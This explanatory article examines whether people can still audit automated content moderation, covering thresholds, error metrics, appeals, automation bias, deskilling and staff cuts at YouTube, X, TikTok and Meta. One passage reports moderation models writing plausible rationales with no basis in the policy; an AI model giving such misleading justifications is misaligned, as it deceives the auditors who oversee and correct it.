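# Human capacity to audit automated content moderation decisions

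## How automated moderation works and what it means to check it

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online platform against the platform's rules and acting on what breaks them. Machines now make most moderation decisions, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. The Board is a body of 21 outside experts that rules on disputed decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Moderation software may remove a post, restrict an account or leave something up. A decision is automated if no person made or confirmed it.

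People still work in these systems as reviewers, who decide whether an individual post or account breaks the rules, and as auditors, who check past decisions to judge how well the system works. Auditors are often former reviewers. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) describes operations in which software decides essentially every eligible item unless the law requires a human to do so. Staff in these operations have moved from deciding cases to sampling decisions, estimating their quality and reporting a figure to executives and regulators. The reliability of that figure depends on the organisation's audit capacity, meaning its staff's ability to find incorrect automated decisions.

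### One post through the system

When a user uploads an image, software first compares it with material the platform has already judged. This matching is the oldest part of the process. According to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, platforms used some automation against copyright infringement as early as 2007 and acknowledged large-scale use against child sexual abuse material from 2009, in both cases only to look for duplicates.

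Meta's Media Matching Service banks hold images and videos that reviewers have marked as breaking or not breaking a rule, and its software applies the same decision to later copies. The software also has to match near copies, which is harder. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of a misleading health headline, a screenshot of that headline, and a third image in which two small wording changes make the headline true. A person can easily tell these apart, but software that matches loosely enough to catch the screenshot also removes the true headline.

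A single mistaken entry in a bank can also cause many wrong removals. A reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia, and Meta's software then removed every copy it found. The Oversight Board found that 215 users appealed and 98 percent of those appeals succeeded, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case.

If the upload matches nothing, it goes to the classifiers, software that scores a post or account for how likely it is to break a rule. At Meta, separate enforcement software turns this prediction into an action, such as deleting the post, demoting it (showing it to fewer people) or sending it to a reviewer. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) formalises a design with two thresholds. In moderation, this would mean that the software removes a post that scores above the upper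 threshold and leaves up a post below the lower one, and a person decides the cases in between. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) described much the same division, with removal where the system is nearly certain and human review where it is less so. Feerst's *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation* gives a more elaborate hypothetical example, in which nudity is banned with an exception for breastfeeding. The software blocks an image if it is more than 95 percent confident that there is a nipple and more than 80 percent confident that there is no baby.

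The company chooses these thresholds and can move them. Early in the Israel-Gaza conflict of 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the confidence its classifiers needed to remove content from the region under its rules on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. This made missed violations less likely, but according to the Oversight Board it also removed a great deal of content that broke no rule. A high threshold lets more violations through. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined 36 posts that the social network Bluesky's automated labelling had probably missed, and found that 22 of them scored 0.55 or more but still fell below the threshold for a label. These results suggest that many misses score just below the threshold, where an auditor with access to the scores could look for them, but they cannot give an error rate for the network because the few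 posts examined were picked for their likeness to known harmful content.

Posts in the middle band join a queue. Meta ranks its queue by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Software settles the user reports it can analyse, so a person does not necessarily read every report. As Meta's *How review teams work* explains, difficult posts go to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, who can pass them on to specialists. Their decisions then become training data for the next version of the software.

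A user whose post is removed can usually appeal, but the appeal may also be decided without a person. Meta removed a video of the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza and rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier score, with no human review at either stage. The last step is quality control, in which people judge some of the decisions again and the platform compares the two sets of answers. Meta is now moving in phases towards what it calls "AI-first enforcement". In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, Meta says it tests each new system against the decisions of its most experienced reviewers before deployment and tracks accuracy afterwards. The reliability of the test before deployment therefore depends on how accurate those reviewers are.

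### Scores and written reasons

To build an older classifier, policy staff write guidelines, annotators use them to label thousands of posts, and engineers train a model on the labels. The model never receives the policy itself, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out. It infers the policy's boundaries from similarities among the labelled posts. The model gives each post a score. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, notes that the same post gets the same score each time, but that a change in the rules often requires retraining.

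A large language model can do the same job from the written rules. Staff put the policy and the post into the model's instructions (the prompt), and the model returns a verdict, often with reasons. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes how this lets a platform change its enforcement by editing text, without a new set of labelled posts. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-reading model, which is also slow and expensive to run on everything. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that the larger model then examines.

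A model's written reasons for a moderation decision are weaker evidence than they seem. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, under some training methods, moderation models trained at Meta produced plausible rationales to support the expected label, even where the rationale had no basis in the policy. An auditor who reads such a rationale learns what could justify the decision, but perhaps nothing about what produced it. Decisions can also be hard to repeat. Lu and colleagues warn that the same model with the same prompt may judge the same borderline post differently on a second run, and Palla and colleagues warn that changing the policy text from paragraphs to bullet points can alter the results.

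Liu and colleagues observed that their models' probabilities bunched near zero and one, because the reasoning often contained the conclusion before the model produced its score. They tried to correct this, partly by averaging over several runs. Without a correction, few posts would land in the middle band of a two-threshold design, and reviewers would see few of the model's doubtful cases.

### Counting the errors

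Automated decisions go wrong in two directions. A wrongful removal (a false positive) is action against content that did not break the rules. A missed violation (a false negative) is rule-breaking content that stays up. Suppose software decides 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the rules:

| | Breaks the rules | Does not break the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 720 | 180 (wrongful removals) | 900 |
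| Left up | 280 (missed violations) | 98,820 | 99,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all posts that break the rules (here 1,000 of 100,000, or 1 percent). Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rules (720 of 900, or 80 percent). Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system removed (720 of 1,000, or 72 percent).

The share of all decisions that were right is much less informative. It is 99.5 percent here, but software that removed nothing would score 99 percent. Because few posts break the rules, wrongful removals are also easier to find than violations left up. One in five removals is a mistake, so an auditor who reads removals will soon find one, but only about one in 350 of the posts left up is a mistake.

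Moving the threshold usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose the company lowered it until the software removed 2,000 posts, 900 of them violations. Recall would rise to 90 percent, but precision would fall to 45 percent, and wrongful removals would increase from 180 to 1,100.

All these figures depend on a judgement about which posts broke the rules, and people often disagree about that. Feerst warns against treating a dispute over what counts as hate speech as a problem of accuracy.

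### Four kinds of check

A person can check automated moderation by confirming a decision before it takes effect, deciding an appeal, auditing a sample of past decisions, or auditing the system as a whole. Companies and regulators tend to call all four "human oversight", although a person learns something different from each.

A reviewer who confirms a decision checks only that post. Suppose the platform in the table also sends 2,000 posts with middling scores to reviewers, who judge every one correctly. Their reviews would not reveal the 180 wrongful removals or the 280 missed violations, because the software decided those posts alone, so the company still would not know its error rate. Having reviewers confirm every removal could measure the software's precision but not its recall, and only if the reviewers judged for themselves. If they approve whatever the software proposes, the records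 will show perfect agreement however accurate the software is. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, calls this situation "quasi-automation" in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

An appeal also concerns one post, which somebody has contested, and may change little beyond it. In the Colombian cartoon case, Meta reversed nearly all of the 215 contested removals but left in place the bank entry that had caused them. Appeals against removals don't reveal violations that moderation missed. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* stresses that the second review is not independent, since it relies on the same policy, training and tools as the first.

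To measure the error rate of automated moderation, an organisation has to sample from all the automated decisions, including those that left posts up, and have people judge each sampled case afresh. The overall error rate can be low even if the software enforces one rule badly. Engadget's *Meta’s Oversight Board raises concerns over automated moderation of hate speech* reports that, in a case about Holocaust denial, the Board told Meta to measure systematically how accurately it enforced its rule on such content.

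A system audit examines the rulebook, the matching banks, the thresholds, the sampling method and the people who do the judging, all of which a sample audit takes for granted. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* explains why this is needed. If the rulebook is wrong or the sample is unrepresentative, the reported quality figure will be wrong too, and nobody inside the measuring process will be able to tell.

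### What audit capacity consists of

Gan and Gan (2026) argue in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that putting reviewers in a process diagram does not establish that they can recognise the relevant errors. They are writing about organisations that rely on automated checks of any kind, but the point applies directly to content moderation. Audit capacity has at least six parts: skill, number of reviewers, time, records, independence and authority. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, covers most of them.

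Skill means knowing the policy, the language and the setting of a post well enough to judge it correctly. Liu and colleagues report that training expert reviewers at Meta typically takes a couple of months, after which they produce a few hundred labels a week, many of which need further rounds of correction. A company that has let its experts go cannot replace them quickly when it discovers a problem, so the number of experts matters as well as their individual ability. To give reviewers enough time, the EDPS recommends a maximum workload per shift and no other duties during oversight work.

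An auditor works from records of the post as it stood at the time, the score, the threshold, the action taken and the version of the policy in force. The policy version is easy to overlook, but in a test set of 50,000 posts built by Lu and colleagues, a single policy change altered the correct label for 10,000.

Independence is a matter of degree, since in-house auditors share a rulebook and tools with the system they measure. The EDPS therefore asks for both internal and third-party audits, and wants them to cover the human operators as well as the software. Authority means that audit findings can lead to changes, and the EDPS checklist includes the power to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Data protection law applies a related test to individual decisions. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), explains that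 a decision still counts as solely automated if a person routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result. The person needs both the competence and the authority to change the result.

### Deferring to the machine and losing the skill

Even a well-staffed team with full records can miss errors because of automation bias and deskilling, which call for different remedies. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a flag, without enough checking. A reviewer who knows the policy well may still approve a wrong removal because the screen shows a high score, or miss a violation because the software did not flag it. Experiments have found this bias in experts as well as novices. Deskilling is the loss of a skill that people no longer practice because a machine does the work. A deskilled reviewer may be willing to overrule the software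 but no longer able to tell when to do so.

The worry about deskilling is older than social media. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on the operators of automated industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers install a machine because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to make sure it is working while that person's skills fade from disuse. She argued that the first people to monitor such a machine can draw on what they learned doing the work by hand, but later generations will lack that experience, so the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

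The two problems probably reinforce each other, since, as the EDPS notes, people who feel unqualified to challenge a system are more inclined to go along with it. Organisations can still tell the problems apart by testing the same reviewers with and without the machine's verdict on the screen. A reviewer who finds most of the errors when the verdict is hidden, but far fewer when it is visible, has the skill and is deferring to the machine. One who finds few errors either way needs practice, which hiding the verdict does not provide. In its checklist, the EDPS asks organisations to test their operators periodically without the system's support. That measures unaided detection, but a second test with the verdict showing is needed to find out whether capable reviewers use that ability in ordinary work.

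## What happened on platforms that replaced reviewers with machines

Large platforms have cut back human review twice. In spring 2020, lockdowns forced them to do it for a few months. Since 2022, several have done it by choice, and they don't expect to reverse it.

### Spring 2020

In March 2020, lockdowns emptied the offices where contractors reviewed posts for YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and much of the work could not move to people's homes. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) quotes Julie Inman Grant, head of eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. She recalled Facebook telling her agency that, for health and safety reasons, outsourced moderators could not view harmful material from home, and that AI was doing the work instead. Facebook also acknowledged that the AI was "still very imperfect" and that people had to stay involved.

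YouTube announced that its software would remove some videos without human review, and warned creators that it would sometimes remove videos that broke no rule. Its enforcement reports give approximate figures for the quarter that was mostly before the lockdowns and the quarter after:

| YouTube videos | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
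| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |

Creators appealed just under 3 percent of removals in both quarters. YouTube reversed about 25 percent of the appealed removals in the first quarter and about half in the second, so precision probably fell, but these figures do not show by how much. The reversals imply at least 161,000 wrongful removals in the second quarter, but nobody contested the other 11 million removals. If half of those were also wrong, the total would exceed five million. That is unlikely, because creators with a good case have more reason to appeal, but the appeals data cannot rule it out.

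YouTube's extra mistakes were partly the result of its decision to risk removing too much rather than too little. In August 2020 it explained that, with fewer reviewers, it had to choose one or the other. It knowingly accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

By September YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that machines could not be as precise as people and that the company wanted human judgement for the more nuanced decisions. Removals fell to about 7.9 million in the third quarter.

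The shortage of reviewers affected Facebook's enforcement of each rule differently. The company took action on 22.5 million pieces of hate speech in the second quarter of 2020, up from 9.6 million in the first, and credited better detection technology for much of the increase. Over the same period, its actions against suicide and self-injury content fell from 1.7 million to 911,000. On Instagram, actions against child nudity and sexual exploitation fell from about a million to 479,000. Facebook explained that it relied heavily on people to review both kinds of content. Unless users posted far less of it, Facebook was missing more violations.

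Facebook could not say how many errors it made that quarter, because it had also stopped some of its measurements. It did not calculate the prevalence of adult nudity or graphic violence on its platform, saying that it had prioritized removing harmful content over measuring it. Prevalence estimates need people to label a sample of posts, so the shortage of reviewers made errors both more likely and harder to count. Facebook also could not always offer appeals, and the number of appeals it reported dropped sharply. Judging accuracy by the number of successful appeals would therefore have made moderation appear to improve.

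Twitter also relied more on automation but promised not to suspend accounts permanently based only on its automated systems, because they could lack the context that people bring. It reported enforcement by half-year, so its figures for January to June 2020 combine about ten weeks of ordinary operation with the lockdown months.

The episode comes close to a natural experiment, since reviewers left because of a virus rather than because anyone had judged the software ready. But other things changed in the same weeks. People spent more time online and posted about a new disease for which platforms were still writing rules. YouTube lowered its removal thresholds. It also stopped issuing most strikes (penalties that can cost a creator the channel) for removals without human review, which gave creators less reason to appeal. Pandemic restrictions also applied to the staff who heard appeals, and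 some reviewers never stopped working. The doubling of YouTube's reversal rate is hard to explain without a real rise in wrongful removals, but nobody can tell how much of that rise came from absent reviewers and how much from lower thresholds.

Evidence on missed violations is weaker. Inman Grant told Axios that her agency saw a 600 percent increase in illegal and harmful content on Facebook and Instagram during the pandemic. It is unclear from her statement what the starting figure was or whether the agency was counting complaints or posts. Bored or frightened people may have posted more abuse, and people at home may have reported more of it. She added that levels later dropped from their peak, which would fit both the return of reviewers and the end of lockdowns.

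### Cuts at X and TikTok

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. The company's next reduction in human review followed, this time for reasons unrelated to public health. That December its head of trust and safety (the department that writes and enforces the rules) told Reuters that the company was relying more on automation and doing away with some manual reviews. X later gave eSafety a breakdown of its cuts, which the regulator published in January 2024. The number of trust and safety staff had fallen by 30 percent worldwide, the number of moderators X employed directly by 52 percent, and the number of trust and safety engineers by 80 percent. Because X lost a larger share of its engineers than of its moderators, it is not obvious that it was replacing people with better software. The loss of engineers also affects auditing, because they are the people who can trace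 a bad decision to a threshold or a faulty entry in a matching bank.

TikTok presented its cuts as a reorganisation. In Berlin it planned to close a trust and safety team of about 150 people, who went on strike in July 2025. The union ver.di said the company was handing the work to AI and outside contractors, and strikers complained that they had trained the machines replacing them. The next month TikTok told staff in Britain that several hundred jobs were at risk. The Communication Workers Union, which represents some of them, called the AI immature and warned that users would be less safe. TikTok replied that it was concentrating the work in fewer places and using new technology to make it faster and more effective. It also said that automation found and removed more than 85 percent of the content it took down for breaking its rules.

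RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that in July 2026 TikTok announced plans to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, mostly in trust and safety, after several rounds of cuts to its moderation team in Singapore. TikTok cited "the latest technological innovations" and left open the possibility of moving more work to business partners. Some of the jobs may therefore reappear at a contractor, so the cuts do not show how much human review TikTok has given up.

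The 85 percent figure is the share of removals made by software. It doesn't measure whether the removals were right or how much the software missed. The share can rise because people are finding less. Suppose software removes 850 posts in a day and reviewers remove another 150. If the company cuts the review team and the remaining reviewers find only 75, the automated share rises from 85 to 92 percent, even though the software is no better and 75 more violations stay up.

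### Meta hands the review queue to language models

Meta's change is the best documented and goes furthest. In 2025, the company focused its own searches for violations on illegal and severe content to make fewer mistakes. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced a plan to deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors, which employ many of the people who review posts. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of these vendors.

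Meta promised to switch to the new systems only where they consistently outperformed its existing methods. Experts would keep designing and evaluating the systems, and people would still make the riskiest decisions, such as final appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta also plans to strengthen an internal team that specializes in applying its rules. It therefore plans to keep mostly the people who would do the auditing and cut mostly those who review ordinary posts.

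The announcement came with results from early tests:

- One system found 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details that no review team had caught.
- Another found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with a rate of mistakes more than 60 percent lower.
- User reports about impersonation of the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80 percent.
- Views of advertisements containing scams and other serious violations fell by 7 percent.

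The solicitation result is the only one that covers both kinds of error, and Meta gave neither the number of posts in the test nor its reviewers' previous error rate. The 5,000 scam attempts are good evidence that software can find things people overlook. An account takeover, for example, may consist of a new location, a changed password and an edited profile, each of which looks harmless to a person who sees it alone. But there is no matching figure for legitimate activity that the system blocked. The fall in celebrity reports is probably a real improvement for users, though it doesn't show how many genuine accounts, fan pages or parodies the software removed to achieve it.

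The co-chairs of the Oversight Board responded within days. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the possible gains, including fewer wrongful removals and less exposure of reviewers to disturbing material. They also urged Meta to publish the results of its tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) so that outsiders could see how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, and they asked for regular audits of the models' performance in actual use.

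The change went faster than "the next few years" suggested. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that large language models had taken over about half of Meta's requests for human review. Meta hoped to raise that share above 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the newspaper's sources expected Meta to save billions of dollars and believed it wanted the money to invest in AI. Meta denied that cost was the motive.

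Accounts of the Financial Times report differ over when this happened. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the replacement of the first half to 2025. Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*, from Ukraine, and UDN's *Meta加速AI取代人工內容審查 藉年省數十億美元抵銷龐大AI支出*, from Taiwan, both date it to "this year", meaning 2026. The later date is more likely because Meta still described the deployment as upcoming in March 2026, and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the company as beginning to deploy systems it had been testing the year before.

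The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, refers to staff, but the other accounts refer to requests for review. These requests are for posts that Meta's software passed to people, often because the classifier was unsure. Language models have therefore taken over a large part of the queue that gave reviewers practice on doubtful cases. A 90 percent reduction in requests would not necessarily mean a 90 percent reduction in staff, since the remaining cases may take longer and reviewers have other work.

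heise online reports that Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' earlier decisions in appeals. As people decide fewer cases, Meta will have fewer new human decisions to correct the models with when slang or policy changes, unless it pays people to label posts for that purpose.

Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark for moderation, The Decoder reports. An audit of decisions made with Gemini would be poor evidence about Muse Spark, even under the same written policy.

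Meta has automated some checks on its own products too. WYSU's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025), a report from the American public broadcaster NPR, describes how people carried out almost all reviews of whether a new feature could endanger children, violate privacy or spread harmful content, until Meta began to automate them. Meta said that it audits the automated assessments, which again leaves people checking a sample of the decisions they used to make.

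The cuts formed part of a wider plan. A 2026 Reuters investigation, quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, found that Meta had considered shrinking many of its teams by 60 percent and having small groups of skilled employees oversee AI "virtual workers". Reuters based this on an internal document and three people familiar with the project. The plan covered the whole company, so readers cannot infer from it how many reviewers or auditors Meta dismissed. It does suggest that Meta expected a few people to be able to supervise a lot of automated work.

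### The 13 percent claim

Meta answers its critics mainly by comparing its systems with humans. In a statement reproduced in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the company said its newer systems make on average 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when they enforce against violating content, and find 10 percent more actual violations. If both figures are right, the systems outperform humans on both measures, which moving a threshold alone usually cannot achieve.

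Infobae (2026) points out that the published accounts of Meta's tests leave out how Meta ran them, what it counted as a mistake and which languages it included, and that nobody outside the company has verified the result. Meta also does not appear to have published the number of posts tested or the human error rate against which it measured the 13 percent reduction. It is unclear from the accounts whether the tests used Gemini or Muse Spark. The result also depends on which humans Meta used for comparison and who decided that they were wrong. A contractor working through a fast queue is easier to outperform than one of the experienced reviewers Meta says it tests its models against.

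The average may hide large differences. Meta reported that its rate of mistakes on sexual solicitation fell by more than 60 percent. If that result comes from the same tests, some other areas must have improved by less than 13 percent, and some may have got worse. But the results may well come from separate tests with different definitions, in which case nobody can combine them. Either way, someone whose post in a less common language is removed under the hate speech rules learns almost nothing from the overall figure.

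The number of mistakes can also rise while the error rate falls. Suppose reviewers get 10 percent of 100,000 decisions wrong, which makes 10,000 mistakes. Software with 13 percent fewer mistakes per decision would get 8.7 percent wrong. If the company used it for 200,000 decisions because it was fast and cheap, the software would make 17,400 mistakes. Meta's claim about the rate could then be true even if its employees and users were correctly reporting more mistakes than before.

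### What employees and users reported

Some employees disputed Meta's account from the start. According to the Financial Times report, as relayed by heise online, they complained that the rollout was too fast, that the models removed or hid harmless posts, and that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance. Meta rejected the criticism. The complaint about measurement is the most serious for auditing, because a company without good measures could not tell whether its models were removing or hiding harmless posts.

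In November 2026 the Guardian published interviews with several anonymous Meta employees, who described "skeleton teams" and systems that misread context, particularly in languages other than English. According to Infobae, they also said that each fault reaches more users because AI acts so much faster than a person. Accounts of the cuts conflict here too. Infobae and Harrison Dupré both report that some teams lost half their people, but Infobae says others were cut to a third of their former size, while Harrison Dupré says others kept two-thirds. Most likely one writer confused a cut of two-thirds with a remainder of two-thirds.

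One employee repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem, then discovered that those teams no longer existed. An employee also said that even people who know someone at Meta struggle to reach anyone who can fix a complicated case. These employees could apparently still recognise a wrong decision, but they had lost the colleagues with the knowledge or authority to correct it. Tests of reviewers' skill would not detect this loss of audit capacity.

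A handful of anonymous employees cannot establish how often the systems fail. They may have seen an unusually bad part of the company, and people whose colleagues have just lost their jobs have reasons to think poorly of the replacement. Their account is better evidence about staffing and broken lines of responsibility, which they could observe directly, than about the overall accuracy of decisions on billions of posts.

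Repro Uncensored, an organisation that monitors online censorship, recorded 657 incidents in 44 countries between January and June 2026. Infobae, drawing on a description of the organisation's report, places 514 of them on Meta's platforms, while some other accounts attribute all 657 to Meta. The organisation counted 210 incidents on Meta in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose almost fivefold if the 2026 figure is 514, and more than sixfold if it is 657.

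A fivefold rise in documented incidents does not show that errors rose fivefold, because the organisation can only count the cases it hears about. More people may have come to it as it became better known or as elections and protests drew attention to account restrictions. Infobae adds that the incidents do not prove that each decision was wrong or that AI caused it. The appeals data may be more informative. Of 296 cases with a reported appeal, only 98 had a documented response, and nobody knows how many of those responses a person wrote. The Oversight Board had recommended human review of difficult account bans that June.

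During the same period, Meta switched its enforcement report from quarterly to half-yearly, and the edition it published in the first half of 2026 covered the second half of 2025. Half-yearly totals make it harder to match a change in removals or appeals to the month a new system took over, which is also a problem with Twitter's figures for early 2020.

### From missing reviewers to missing skill

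YouTube's figures are the best evidence that errors rise when reviewers leave, and Facebook's suggest that more violations then stay up under rules that rely heavily on people to enforce them. But both companies were using 2020 software, and neither replaced reviewers because that software was ready. Meta's language models may well be better than those systems and many tired contractors. Its unpublished tests are a reason to take that possibility seriously, but they don't settle it.

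The 2020 episode is an even worse guide to deskilling. The reviewers were away for months and came back still knowing the policies, so YouTube could undo its decision when it disliked the results. The cuts of 2022 to 2026 are harder to reverse. A company that has ended its contracts must find new reviewers, and it needs someone who knows the work well enough to train them. At Meta, training an expert reviewer takes a couple of months.

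The remaining reviewers' skills could improve or decline. With routine cases gone, Meta's specialists might spend more time on difficult ones and get better at judging them. But if they see mainly appeals and cases the model refers to them, they will rarely see mistakes that the model makes with high confidence and nobody appeals, and they may lose their sense of what an ordinary post in a given language looks like. Neither the size of a team nor the accuracy of the software shows which is happening.

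To learn whether reviewers' unaided detection had changed, a platform would have had to test it before the switch to machines and again, on comparable posts, a year later. YouTube's figures from 2020, TikTok's 85 percent and Meta's test results contain no such measurement. Meta's comparison uses human performance as the baseline that its software has to beat. The company has reported how many fewer mistakes its systems make than people, but not how many of the systems' remaining mistakes its reviewers can find.

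## What an auditor has to know and be able to see

An auditor needs several skills and a usable record of each decision to find the mistakes that remain in an automated system. Companies can teach some of these skills in a course and have to hire for others, and a few come only from deciding many cases.

### The skills and where they come from

An auditor has to know the written policy, and most of the difficulty is in its exceptions. A rule against supporting terrorist groups normally allows news reporting, satire and condemnation, so the same clip of an attack may break the rule on one account and be acceptable on another. Software can confuse acceptable posts with prohibited ones. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, by Lien and Vishwanath, mentions a broadcaster who criticised a cleric in Egyptian Arabic and whose posts Facebook wrongly flagged as promoting terrorism.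 A trainee can learn the text of such a rule in a few days, but telling satire from praise takes practice on many borderline posts, ideally with an experienced colleague correcting mistakes.

The auditor also needs to know the language of the post and the slang and politics of the place it came from. According to Lien and Vishwanath, a Facebook manager disclosed that most of the company's Mandarin reviewers were in Singapore, although much of the content came from Taiwan and Hong Kong. A reviewer in Singapore may understand every word of a Taiwanese post and still not know which politician a nickname refers to. A short course can't teach this, so companies have to hire people who already have the knowledge and who keep it current by reading new posts.

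Some users disguise what they write. The Star's *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job*, a Bloomberg article based on interviews with 13 professional reviewers, gives examples from child grooming. An adult trying to move a child to a less strict platform may write "Let's party" or "Meet me on the ghost app". Once a platform catches the phrase, the adult puts an X between the letters. Training material can list known tricks, but offenders change them quickly, so people learn to recognise new ones mainly from recent cases.

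An auditor who knows how classifiers fail has a better idea of where to look, such as just below the threshold. A classifier can also drift, becoming less accurate as posts change after its training, for example when a harmless word becomes a slur. The auditor can detect drift by comparing error rates month by month. Confident errors never reach the review queue, so the auditor has to deliberately sample decisions with extreme scores.

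Auditors also need to check the stated reasons for decisions. A reviewer of TikTok videos told Bloomberg that the software had pointed to a low fuel gauge on a dashboard when it should have pointed to the speedometer, which read 200 kilometres per hour. The verdict may well have been right, in which case an auditor who checked only verdicts would have missed the fault. A course can teach these general patterns, but people learn a particular system's tendencies from its errors.

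Experience with cases does not teach reviewers statistics, and it can mislead them. The same reviewer estimated that the software failed him up to 70 percent of the time, and another estimated about 80 percent. Both may be right about the cases they saw, but reviewers mostly see posts that software or users have picked out, so neither number is an error rate for the whole system.

Auditors need the same caution with figures that look good. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the performance figures that eight platforms published for the second half of 2025 under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52. These can all be true because so few posts break the rules, but the recall means that the software left up nearly half of the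 violations. YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.99 for user content and a recall of 0.0015, which would mean that its software found 15 of every 10,000 violations. Auditors can easily be taught this arithmetic, but they would have to ask YouTube whether it calculated recall in some unusual way.

Auditors also have to view disturbing material long enough to judge it. A former Facebook reviewer quoted by RMIT said that reviewers must watch a video to the end and determine exactly where it breaks a policy. This can do lasting harm. RMIT reports that 140 former reviewers at one consultancy were diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder, so tolerance can't be assumed to grow with practice. Meta lets reviewers blur images or remove the colour, but a recent Australian study casts doubt on whether this helps, and blurring may hide the detail that decides the case. Training can prepare people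 for the work, but shorter shifts and rotation probably matter more.

Former reviewers are better candidates to train as auditors than statisticians are, because an experienced reviewer can probably learn enough about sampling in a few weeks, whereas a statistician would need months of casework to recognise coded hate speech. The team should also include a statistician to design the samples.

### The record of each decision

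Even an expert can judge only what the record contains.

| Item in the record | What an auditor cannot check without it |
|---|---|
| The post and its context (caption, thread, account) | Whether the decision was right |
| Policy version | Whether the decision was wrong at the time or the rule has changed since |
| Model version, threshold and any prompt | Whether the fault still exists and which other decisions share it |
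| Score or stated reason | Whether the software was unsure or confidently wrong |
| What the reviewer saw | Whether the reviewer judged alone, followed the machine's verdict or read only a translation |
| The action and its time | Whether the penalty fitted the violation and how long the post stayed up |
| Any appeal and who decided it | Whether a person has already looked at the case again |

Context is easily lost when a company keeps only part of the record. The head of a child safety software firm told Bloomberg that software might not be able to tell whether someone who says "I'm going to kill you" while streaming the game *Call of Duty* is playing or making a threat. An auditor could not tell either if the company had kept the transcript of the stream but deleted the video.

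A missing post can make a review impossible. The DSA lets users take disputes with platforms to independent settlement bodies. Platforms are unable or unwilling to provide the content in the vast majority of disputes about suspended accounts, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reports that the centre had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions by the end of March 2026 and had seen the relevant content in fewer than 150 of those it decided. It ruled for the user by default in the rest, so those rulings are not evidence that the suspensions were wrong. Platforms have some reason for caution. The Sun Malaysia reported that YouTube argued in 2025 that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data.

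The EU's public database of moderation decisions has the same gap on a much larger scale. Trujillo and colleagues collected 630 million records from it for the second half of 2025. The records contain only metadata, such as the grounds for a decision and the kind of restriction, and outsiders cannot connect them to particular posts. Researchers can use them to count decisions and compare platforms, but cannot judge whether a particular removal was right. They often cannot tell which language a post was in. *Automated Transparency* (2024) found that platforms had filled in the language for only about half of the records in its dataset.

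### Material that few people may lawfully view

Sometimes the company has kept the post but the auditor is not allowed to look at it. Many countries make it a crime to possess images of child sexual abuse, with narrow exceptions for bodies such as the police and official hotlines. So a platform cannot simply send an outside auditor a random sample of these removals.

Platforms find known abuse images largely with hash lists. A hash is a short code that software computes from an image so that it can recognise the image again without storing a copy. An outsider who obtained a list could not tell from the codes whether an entry came from an abuse image or a family photograph. The organisations that maintain the lists also keep them confidential, partly because offenders could test their files against a public list.

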